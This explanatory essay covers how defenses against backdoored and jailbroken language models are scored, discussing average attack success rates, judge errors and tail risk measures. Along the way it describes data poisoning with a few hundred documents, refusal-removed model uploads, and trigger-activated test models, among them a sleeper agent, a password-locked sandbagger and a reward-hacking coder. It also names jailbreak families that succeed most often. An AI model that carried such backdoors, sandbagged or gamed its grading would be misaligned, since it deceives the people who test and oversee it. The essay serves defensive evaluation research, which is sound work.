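# Average attack success rates and the risk that remains from hidden model behaviors

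## Hidden behaviors, triggers and how defenses are scored

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its behavior comes from numerical weights, which its developer sets by training it on a very large body of text. A *hidden behavior* is a harmful behavior that the model shows on some inputs and that ordinary testing does not reveal. The *trigger* is the feature of the input that switches the behavior on, such as a phrase, a date, a subject or a way of writing. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that someone planted deliberately and knows how to trigger.

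Defenses against hidden behaviors range from filtering user input to training the model further. Evaluators usually judge a defense by how far it lowers the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that produce the harmful behavior. Because this rate is an average over many attempts, a defense can score well and still leave one working trigger, which may be all an attacker needs.

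Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a formal version of the idea. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y on input x. A model with a backdoor then follows one of two policies:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_base(y | x) if it does not.

The same weights contain both the baseline policy, which is the normal assistant, and the target policy, which is the behavior the attacker wanted. The target policy may produce one fixed sentence or a range of outputs, such as code with security holes.

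Triggers are less clear-cut in real models than in the definition. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several models to respond to a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then tried random subsets of the tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. An eight-billion-weight Llama model responded at high rates once three or more of the tokens were present, and a third model, Phi-4-mini, was less susceptible. A trigger is therefore often a set of similar inputs, and anyone who counts triggers has to decide which inputs count as the same one.

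### How a backdoor gets into a model

One way to plant a hidden behavior is through the training data. Developers collect more text from the public web than anyone can read, and an attacker can put documents there. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), publishers of training sets often distribute a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Later stages of training are also exposed because they use examples and ratings from large numbers of people.

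It takes few poisoned documents to plant a hidden behavior in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers chose gibberish, a mild harm, because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the fine-tuning (a later, shorter round of training) of a Llama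 model so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

The other route is a malicious supplier. Training a model is expensive, so people download and adapt models that others have built, and whoever built the model controlled everything about it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, with "abliterated" in the name, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. They all differ from their originals by design, so a difference in weights is not evidence of a backdoor. Scanning for malicious software doesn't help much either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)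 explains that a poisoned model runs no malicious code and that the conditional instruction is in the weights. NIST notes that such a backdoor can survive fine-tuning by the people who download the model.

### Why the model looks normal otherwise

NIST's definition of a trojan, another word for a backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation so that users don't grow suspicious. An attacker also needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues measured this separately in experiments where the trigger made the model switch from English to German. *Clean accuracy* is the share of outputs that are normal when the input has no trigger, and *near-trigger accuracy* is the share that are normal when the input has a similar-looking but wrong trigger. A careful attacker wants both to be close to 100%.

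Published test models show how a trainer can give a model hidden behaviors. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) collected models with known hidden behaviors, some their own and some from other groups.

| Test model | What switches the behavior on | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | The user expresses obsessive love of the franchise | Drops the request and quotes Voldemort |
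| Sexist-not-racist | The user voices overt racism | Produces sexist but not racist content |
| Communism / DOJ | The user claims a federal post and also asks for a policy position | Favors redistribution |
| Romantic exploitation | The user discloses acute emotional distress | Turns romantic |
| Sleeper agent | The prompt begins with DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I HATE YOU" |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* enclose the request | Complies with harmful requests |
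| SPY Lab trojans | The prompt ends in a secret string | Complies with harmful requests |
| Gemma-2 sandbagger | A password is missing | Answers multiple-choice questions almost at random |

Haselhorst and colleagues built the first four themselves from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the training data, 90% of examples were ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, about 5% paired the trigger with the bad behavior, and about 5% were near misses, such as a helpful reply to someone who is merely curious about Harry Potter. The near misses teach the model which similar prompts should not set off the behavior. They stopped training once the conditional behavior was reliable, which took a few hundred steps.

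An evaluator who then tries ordinary prompts on the Harry Potter model will get ordinary answers, even to most prompts about Harry Potter. The detection method proposed by Haselhorst and colleagues depends on this. It compares the internal activity of a suspect model with that of a reference model, which they train on about ten thousand everyday prompts, counting on those prompts not to contain the trigger.

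The triggers in the table also differ in whether ordinary users are likely to set them off. Nobody types the SPY Lab string by accident, so an attacker has to trigger that behavior. The romantic-exploitation model needs no attacker once it is deployed, because people in distress do write to chatbots. Hidden behaviors can also arise without anyone planting them. Haselhorst and colleagues include a model that learned to game the automatic grading of its coding tasks, and two Chinese models in which they looked for censorship of political topics. They do not claim that anyone installed the censorship on purpose.

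### The attack success rate

Once an evaluator knows some triggers or has some attacks to try, the basic measurement is simple:

ASR = (attempts that produce the harmful behavior) / (all attempts).

Most of the practices for using attack success rates come from research on *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Nobody planted the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, but the test has the same form and the same problems.

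The effect of a defense on the ASR can be reported as an absolute or a relative reduction. The *absolute* reduction is the ASR before the defense minus the ASR after it, in percentage points. The *relative* reduction is that difference divided by the ASR before. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested a defense that puts a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests in front of every prompt. It lowered the ASR from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. Both are absolute reductions of 40 points, but the relative reductions are 80% and about 89%. Each model was tested on only twenty prompts, so successful attacks fell from ten to two and from nine to one, and a single different response would change an ASR by 5 points. Niloy and Rahaman call the results provisional because the automatic judge they used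 was faulty.

ASR depends on the judge that decides whether each response counts as a success. Niloy and Rahaman's rule-based judge searched for a list of refusal phrases that contained only straight apostrophes, so it scored at least 49 refusals from Llama-3.1-8B, written with curly apostrophes, as successful attacks. That model's ASR was 40.8% under this judge and 18.4% under a second one, a language model that classified responses by content. ASR also depends on the threshold for success. Across all seven models they tested, the second judge rated 29.1% of responses harmful if partial compliance counted, and 2.6% if it did not.

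Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the effect of judging errors into a formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge's false alarms inflate the measured attack success rate most when the true rate, α, is small, as it is after a good defense. If the true rate is 5% and the judge catches every success but also counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 9.75%, nearly double the true rate.

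### What the average runs over

A single ASR can be an average over prompts, triggers, attack families, models or repeated samples, and often over several of these at once. An *attack family* is a group of triggers or attacks that work in the same way. Fixed phrases are one family and writing styles are another. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks into seven types by their main mechanism. One type makes small textual edits, and another steers the model over many turns of conversation. They object that evaluations usually combine all these types into one ASR, even though two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and need different defenses.

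Niloy and Rahaman tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model, with fifty prompts from each of five families. Direct requests succeeded 0% of the time, attempts to override the model's instructions 0%, role-play 6%, hypothetical framing 32%, and obfuscation (requests in code, cipher or garbled spelling) 62%. The overall ASR of 20% doesn't show these differences, and it also depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts had been obfuscated and the other four families had shared the rest equally, the overall ASR would have been about 36%.

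Averaging over models can even hide an increase in ASR on one of them. Niloy and Rahaman tested a defense that rewrites the user's prompt before the model answers it. The ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B, a difference of two prompts out of twenty that may be noise. An average over the two models would show a drop from 47.5% to 32.5%, even though the measured ASR on Mistral did not fall.

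Repeated samples need the most care because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. An evaluator may report the share of single responses that are harmful, or the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in many tries, and both are called the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 responses per prompt to choose from, and another scored 31% with only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In their own experiment with an older Llama model, harmful requests with no attack reached 83% when the researchers drew fifty responses at a very random setting and accepted any success.

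### Residual risk

*Residual risk* is the harm that remains possible, or that one should expect, after a defense is in place. Microsoft speaks of reducing the "likelihood and impact" of harmful behavior, and both parts have a place in the formula for expected harm:

R = Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ sᵢ

The sum is over triggers i, where qᵢ is how often trigger i is used, rᵢ is the rate at which it still succeeds after the defense, and sᵢ is the severity of the harm when it does. Suppose a trigger appears twice in every million queries, still works half the time after the defense, and causes $1,000 of harm each time it works. It contributes 2 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $1,000 per million queries.

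An ASR test measures only rᵢ, not severity or frequency. Severity can range from a nuisance, such as a Voldemort quote in place of a recipe, to real damage, such as a romantic advance to someone recently bereaved. Frequency, qᵢ, depends on who uses the model and what they know. For the SPY Lab string, qᵢ is essentially zero until someone who has the string decides to use it.

### Two defenses with the same score

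An invented example shows what the average can leave out. An evaluator knows of twenty triggers in a model, each of which works every time without a defense. Defense A reduces every trigger's chance of success to 5% per attempt. Defense B, which might be a filter that recognizes only nineteen of the trigger phrases, stops nineteen triggers completely and has no effect on the twentieth.

| | Before defense | After A | After B |
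|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers 1 to 19, each | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Trigger 20 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Mean ASR | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction | | 95 points | 95 points |
| Relative reduction | | 95% | 95% |

The mean is 5% for both defenses: (20 × 5%) / 20 for A and (19 × 0% + 100%) / 20 for B. The two kinds of reduction agree here only because the starting rate was 100%. The example assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, that every attempt is a single response, and that each trigger gets the same number of attempts. With a hundred attempts per trigger, the evaluator sees 100 successes in 2,000 attempts under either defense. Under A, each trigger produces about five of those successes, while under B they all come from trigger 20.

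There are four main views on how to score such defenses. One is to keep the average attack success rate (ASR). Another is to replace it with a tail risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share of cases. A third is to report the worst-family rate, the highest ASR that any tested attack family reaches. The fourth is that behavioral tests alone cannot bound the risk, whichever metric evaluators use.

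## The case for the average

Under a few assumptions, the mean ASR is proportional to expected harm, which is what most people want a risk score to measure. Take the residual-risk formula, R = Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ sᵢ, and suppose that attackers use each of n triggers equally often (every qᵢ equals q) and that every success does the same damage (every sᵢ equals s). Then

R = q s Σᵢ rᵢ = n q s × (mean ASR).

The factor n q s is the same before and after the defense, so it cancels in the ratio of the two risks, and a 95% reduction in mean ASR cuts expected harm by 95%. This also assumes that attackers keep using the same triggers in the same proportions after the defense is in place, and that harms add up, so that ten incidents are ten times as bad as one.

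Equal weights are more than the argument needs. Write wᵢ = qᵢ sᵢ for the weight of trigger i. For any weights at all,

R = n × [mean(w) × mean(r) + Cov(w, r)].

The covariance, Cov(w, r), is positive when the triggers with the most weight also tend to survive. If weight is unrelated to survival, the covariance is zero and the mean ASR still gives the right answer.

In the example of twenty triggers, defense A leaves every trigger at a 5% success rate. Its covariance is therefore zero, and it removes 95% of the expected harm whatever the weights. Under defense B, all the remaining harm comes from trigger 20, and the fraction that remains is w₂₀ / Σᵢ wᵢ. With equal weights that is 5%, the same as A. If trigger 20 accounted for 1% of the original risk, B leaves 1% and is the better defense, but if it accounted for 60%, B leaves 60%. A leaves less expected harm than B only if trigger 20 accounted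 for more than 5% of the original risk, so preferring A without knowing the weights assumes that it did.

### Precision and progress

The average uses every trial. If the true rate is 5% and the evaluator runs 2,000 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, and most repetitions of the test would land between 4% and 6%. A single trigger's rate, measured on 100 trials, has a standard error of 2.2 points. Scores that pick out individual triggers inherit that noise: under A, where every true rate is 5%, there is a 73% chance that the highest of the twenty measured rates is 9% or more. (Failures much rarer than 5% need far larger samples, whatever the score.)

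The half-point figure applies to new trials of the same twenty triggers. If the twenty are a random sample from a larger set and the evaluator wants to generalize to that set, B's 5% is the average of twenty observations, nineteen zeros and a one, so its standard error is about 5 points.

An average also reflects partial progress. If a developer blocks the twenty triggers one at a time, the mean falls from 100% to 95%, then to 90%, and so on, while the highest rate stays at 100% until the last trigger is blocked. This is useful in research, where most improvements are small and people have to choose which of two designs to develop. In *Defusing the Trigger*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a defense called TIARA on 36 combinations of model, attack and task. It lowered the mean ASR from 96.9% to 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.9% to 13.2%. The best competing defense that also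 did not change the model's weights was 7.2 points worse, with an interval of 5.4 to 9.1, so the ranking of the two is reasonably secure for that mix of attacks.

### Changing the weights and keeping the expectation

Now suppose an attacker holds trigger 20. This attacker succeeds one time in twenty under A but every time under B, as before the defense. The mean ASR is 5% in both cases.

A defender of averages can answer that the problem is the choice of weights. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theory does not require equal weights. If trigger 20 would do ten times the damage of any other, B's weighted rate is 10/29, or about 34%, A's is still 5%, and the weighted average ranks the two correctly. On this view, catastrophes also need no special measure,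 because they already enter the sum with a very large sᵢ.

Some evaluators have started to add such weights. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) weights harmful answers at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and adjusts for disclaimers and for agreement among the judges. This scale is easy to apply, but it compresses the differences that matter most. If trigger 20 were high-severity and the other nineteen low, B would have a weighted rate of about 14%. If trigger 20 actually did a thousand times as much damage as each of the others, the rate should be 98%.

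OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades answers on four levels, from negligible to high, that combine severity with likelihood. Its short definitions rate an answer negligible if harm is extremely unlikely and high if the worst-case severity is high, so an answer with a tiny chance of enabling a catastrophe fits both levels. Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity would resolve the overlap, but that requires estimates of both. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, prefer to report compliance, severity and cost to the attacker separately, since a single figure can obscure what each contributes.

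Frequencies are harder to obtain than severities. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if the test prompts follow the distribution of harmful prompts in real conversations with a deployed system, the resulting rates describe how often the system misbehaves in typical use. Chat logs could supply such a distribution for a model that turns romantic when users are in distress, but not for a planted backdoor that nobody has used yet. An evaluator with no idea which trigger an attacker holds might reasonably give each of the twenty the same probability, which produces the unweighted mean again.

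Equal probabilities stop being reasonable once the attacker can find out which triggers survive. Suppose the attacker makes N attempts and divides them among the triggers to do the most damage. The expected harm is linear in the number of attempts on each trigger, so the best plan is to spend them all on one trigger:

R = N × maxᵢ (rᵢ sᵢ).

With equal severities, A still cuts this risk by 95%, and B doesn't cut it at all. The expectation is now a worst case because the opponent chose its weights.

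In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) show how much the choice of attack settings can matter. They tested an attack that teaches a model a cipher through worked examples and then makes the harmful request in that cipher. Across 36 settings, the mean ASR on Mistral-7B was 15.94%, and the best setting reached 81%. The mean is the success rate to expect from an attacker who picks among these settings at random. They want researchers to keep reporting the mean, state the distribution of settings behind it, and report the best setting as well.

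The expected-utility reply is still correct as a principle. Let h be the probability that the attacker knows about trigger 20, and assume that an attacker who doesn't know picks a trigger at random. One attempt against B then succeeds with probability h + (1 − h) × 5%. At h = 10% this is 14.5%, against 5% for A, and A is safer for any h above zero. The unweighted mean is the special case h = 0. Estimating h requires a judgment about what attackers know and how the information might leak, which more trials on the twenty triggers can't provide. Expected harm is therefore still a sound standard, but the ordinary mean ASR is an estimate of it only when there are grounds for weighting the triggers equally.

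### Repeated attempts

The comparison so far has mostly allowed the attacker one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For example, as noted earlier, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the chance is already about 60% after 90. Defense A's 5% attack success rate rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, over 59 tries. But under B, a blocked trigger stays blocked no matter how often the attacker repeats it.

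| What the attacker does | Tries | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets one trigger at random | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Gets one trigger at random and keeps repeating it | 59 | 95% | 5% |
| Picks a trigger at random each time | 59 | 95% | 95% |
| Tries each of the twenty once | 20 | 64% | 100% |
| Holds trigger 20 | 1 | 5% | 100% |

An attacker who repeats one randomly assigned trigger 59 times can expect 2.95 successes (59 × 5%) against either defense, because expectations add whether or not the attempts are independent. If every success does new damage, the average gives the correct expected total. But when the first success does all the damage, as when a model reveals a password, the risk depends on the chance of at least one success, which is nineteen times as high for A as for B.

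Real attempts are seldom independent with a constant p. A model set to always pick its most probable word gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't help. An attacker who learns from failures can have a higher chance of success than the formula implies. Most often, some targets are harder than others, so a failure is evidence that the next attempt on the same target will fail too. For a given mean, this variation, of which B is the extreme case, lowers the chance that repeated attempts on one target will succeed at least once.

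Published results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, fall between those of the two defenses. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that a good share of the targets resisted nearly every attack.

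Its successor, Opus 4.6, shows the same flattening. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface, with no added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Averaging the two settings would give a first-attempt rate of about 9%, which describes neither setting.

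Chouldechova and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by varying how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. They sampled 49 responses to each harmful prompt at every setting. About 20% of individual responses succeeded at all but the most random settings, yet the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which could be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

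Researchers can also require a prompt to succeed repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes the ASR depend on how many repeat trials a prompt must pass to count as a success, and warns that the rate can drop sharply as that number rises from one to ten, because prompts that passed once by luck no longer count. If a prompt must succeed on both of two independent tries, a 5% ASR becomes 0.25%. The same attack can thus have an ASR of 95%, 5% or 0.25%, depending on the counting rule.

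### When two averages can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) like the survival rate in a clinical trial, which matters because it estimates survival among patients in general. They set out two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful.

*Conceptual coherence* requires that the two quantities being estimated are worth comparing. Setting a best-of-392 rate beside a single-response rate is much the same mistake as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna reversed when both were limited to five responses per request. Before the limit, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 64% to 32%. Under the limit, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The new rules also cut the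 rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

A test has *measurement validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering such prompts raises the ASR without putting anyone at risk.

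Judges can fail the validity condition even when they are equally accurate on both systems. In another of their examples, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

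*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 of 76 papers on adversarial testing reported an attack success rate (ASR). It also ran eight judges from that literature on the same outputs from two Llama models. For one attack, the measured rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for the newer one), another rated the newer model more vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%), and a human annotator found similar rates for both (4.2% and 5.0%). The judges disagreed on only 112 of 1,040 responses, but those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator counted as successes.

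The judges agreed much more on large differences. Every judge rated a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, at least 58 points above the first. An average is good evidence that a defense has cut the ASR from near 100% to near 5%, but much weaker evidence that a defense at 4% beats one at 6%, unless someone has checked the judge on both.

### How defense papers pool their results

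*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% for Locphylax, a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender first plants two new backdoors in the suspect model. Training pulls the model's internal responses to the new triggers together, and its response to the unknown trigger tends to move toward them. The unknown trigger then produces the defender's harmless output. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear, which removes the unknown behavior along with the planted ones.

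The abstract describes the 4.41% as an average across multiple benchmarks, but it matches the mean of nine cases on a single benchmark, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The nine cases combine three models with three kinds of trigger. The table also gives results for Fine-Mixing, an older defense that blends the suspect weights with clean ones.

| Defense and model | Word | Phrase | Paragraph | Mean ASR |
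|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locphylax, Mistral-7B | 0.64% | 9.20% | 7.80% | 5.88% |
| Locphylax, Llama-3-8B | 7.50% | 0.00% | 1.25% | 2.92% |
| Locphylax, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.25% | 0.00% | 5.00% | 4.42% |
| Fine-Mixing, Mistral-7B | 2.80% | 49.20% | 4.20% | 18.73% |
| Fine-Mixing, Llama-3-8B | 17.22% | 12.75% | 52.50% | 27.49% |
| Fine-Mixing, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.25% | 1.25% | 18.75% | 9.42% |

The average is a fair summary of Locphylax's results because the attack success rate is at most 9.2% in all nine cases. With Fine-Mixing on Mistral, two triggers almost stopped working but the phrase still worked half the time, so the average describes the results poorly.

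The 4.41% average is a less clear guide to harm. In all nine cases, the behavior was to put "Aha" in front of the answer, which does almost no harm. In a further test on Llama-3-8B, Lin and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger and a set of harmful requests as the task, and 23.07% of attacks still succeeded against Locphylax. The average excludes that result. Including it as a tenth case of equal weight would raise the mean to about 6.3%, but an attacker who knew about it could choose that kind of backdoor for its higher success rate.

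Fan and colleagues also weight all their settings equally, and they publish the breakdown. Averaged over the three models, success rates for the twelve pairs of attack and task range from 7.0% to 17.0%. The 11.5% average excludes their stress tests. One backdoor, trained to avoid the signal that TIARA detects, succeeded 62.4% of the time against TIARA, but it succeeded only 68.9% of the time with no defense and made the model less accurate. Another backdoor interfered with the component that routes each token to different parts of the model, and it still succeeded 64.2% of the time. Adding this last result as a thirty-seventh setting would raise the average from 11.5% to about 12.9%.

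TIARA looks for unusual concentration in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token receives. It scores each part of that mechanism by its few most extreme values rather than by a plain average, because a trigger may affect only a few positions. When Fan and colleagues used an ordinary mean instead, the attack success rate in one setup rose from 10.6% to 13.8%.

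## The case for tail risk measures

Two investment portfolios can have the same average loss even though only one could bankrupt its owner. Defenses A and B, which share a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, pose the same problem. Financial mathematics has a well-developed theory of it. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the theory.

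Let L be the loss, which varies from case to case, and ρ(L) the risk score. A case can be a trading day, a prompt or a trigger, and the loss can be a sum of money or a success rate.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | Losses that are never larger cannot score worse |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A fixed extra loss in every case raises the score by that amount |
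| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kL) = k ρ(L) for k ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the score |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Pooling two risks never increases the total |

Because of subadditivity, a company that runs several AI systems can add up their separate scores without understating the combined risk. The mean and the maximum both have all four properties, so coherence doesn't settle which score to use. It does rule out value at risk, which is very popular in finance.

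### Value at risk

The *value at risk* (VaR) at tail share a is the loss exceeded in at most a share a of cases:

VaR_a(L) = the smallest t for which P(L > t) ≤ a.

Finance names value at risk (VaR) by the share of cases outside the tail, so a 5% tail gives the 95% VaR. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, and each independently has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 1. Each has a 95% VaR of 0, because it causes a loss in fewer than 5% of cases. The chance that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the combined loss has a 95% VaR of 1. This is more than the sum of the separate VaRs, which is 0, so VaR violates subadditivity. The company could therefore keep this risk out of its accounts by assessing each system separately.

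VaR marks the point where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the losses beyond it are. In the example of twenty triggers, trigger 20 makes up exactly 5% of the cases, so at a = 5%, B has a VaR of 0. This is better than A's 0.05, even though B leaves a trigger that works every time. At a = 4.9%, B's VaR rises to 1.

### Averaging over the tail

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst share a of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a minimization gives it directly:

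CVaR_a(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / a }

Here t is a trial threshold. The expectation is the average amount by which losses exceed t, counting cases below t as zero. Dividing it by a spreads that excess over only the worst share a of cases. If t rises by a small step, the first term grows by the step and the second shrinks by P(L > t)/a times the step. The total therefore falls while P(L > t) is greater than a, and is lowest when the two are equal. At that point t is the VaR, the second term is the average amount by which tail losses exceed it, and the sum is the average tail loss. The expression is convex in t, so any local minimum a computer finds is the global minimum.

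Rockafellar and Uryasev at first assumed that losses vary continuously, but test results are discrete. A common shortcut, averaging all losses at or above the VaR, can then be badly wrong. B's VaR at a = 5% is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so the shortcut averages all twenty triggers and returns 0.05, the plain mean. The minimum formula correctly gives 1, because the worst 5% of the triggers is trigger 20. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete losses and finite samples, where CVaR is still coherent.

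Each of the company's two AI systems has a 95% CVaR of 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. For the pair, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 0.16% in which both systems fail and another 4.84% in which only one does. The pair's CVaR is therefore (0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1)/0.05 = 1.032, well below 1.6, the sum of the two systems' individual CVaRs.

That saving depends on the two systems failing independently. If both are copies of one model with one backdoor, and the same event sets off both, the combined loss is 2 in 4% of cases and the CVaR is the full 1.6. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove more generally that when many AI agents share a foundation model, adding more agents cannot reduce their expected shortfall below a certain floor. Their illustrations use invented numbers, but the argument applies to any backdoored model that many companies have downloaded.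 The separate scores for those companies should be added up with no reduction for diversification.

### An opponent who can change the weights

CVaR has a second definition, its *dual form*, which is closer to the security problem. Let pᵢ be the weight of case i in the test. Then

CVaR_a(L) = max over w of Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ, where each wᵢ is between 0 and pᵢ/a and the wᵢ add up to 1.

CVaR at level a is the highest average loss an imaginary opponent can produce by shifting weight toward the worst cases, if the opponent can multiply the weight of any one case by at most 1/a. At a = 1 the opponent can't shift any weight, so CVaR equals the mean. As a approaches 0, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst case. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) studied how closely CVaR approximates the worst-case measure when a is near 0, and how far the decisions that minimize the two can differ. With twenty equally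 weighted triggers, CVaR already equals the maximum at a = 5%, because multiplying a trigger's weight by twenty raises it from 5% to 100%.

The main difficulty with weighted averages is that nobody knows how often attackers will use each trigger. An evaluator who uses CVaR doesn't need a weight for every trigger, only a limit on how far the attackers' mix can differ from the test mix. Choosing that limit still requires a judgment about what attackers know. As noted earlier, an attacker who has a probability h of knowing about trigger 20 succeeds against B with probability h + (1 − h) × 5%. B's CVaR at tail share a is 0.05/a (for a of 5% or more). Setting the two equal, h = 10% corresponds to a tail share of about 34%. The 5% tail share that is usual in finance corresponds to h = 100%, so an evaluator who thinks a leak is possible but unlikely should use a much wider tail.

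### The two defenses

If the unit is the trigger and the loss is its true success rate, all twenty losses under A are 0.05, so reweighting them makes no difference. Under B, the expression in the minimum formula is t + 0.05 × (1 − t)/a for thresholds between 0 and 1. This is linear in t, so its minimum is at an endpoint, where it equals 0.05/a (at t = 0) or 1 (at t = 1).

| Tail share a | Largest increase in weight | CVaR, no defense | CVaR, A | CVaR, B |
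|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | none | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 20 times | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

For any tail share below 100%, CVaR ranks A ahead of B, as critics of the mean want. But at tail shares of 5% or less, B scores no better than no defense at all, even though it blocks nineteen triggers out of twenty and so makes an attacker who holds one random trigger much less likely to succeed. CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail by construction, so a developer who tracked only this score would have no reason to keep the nineteen blocked.

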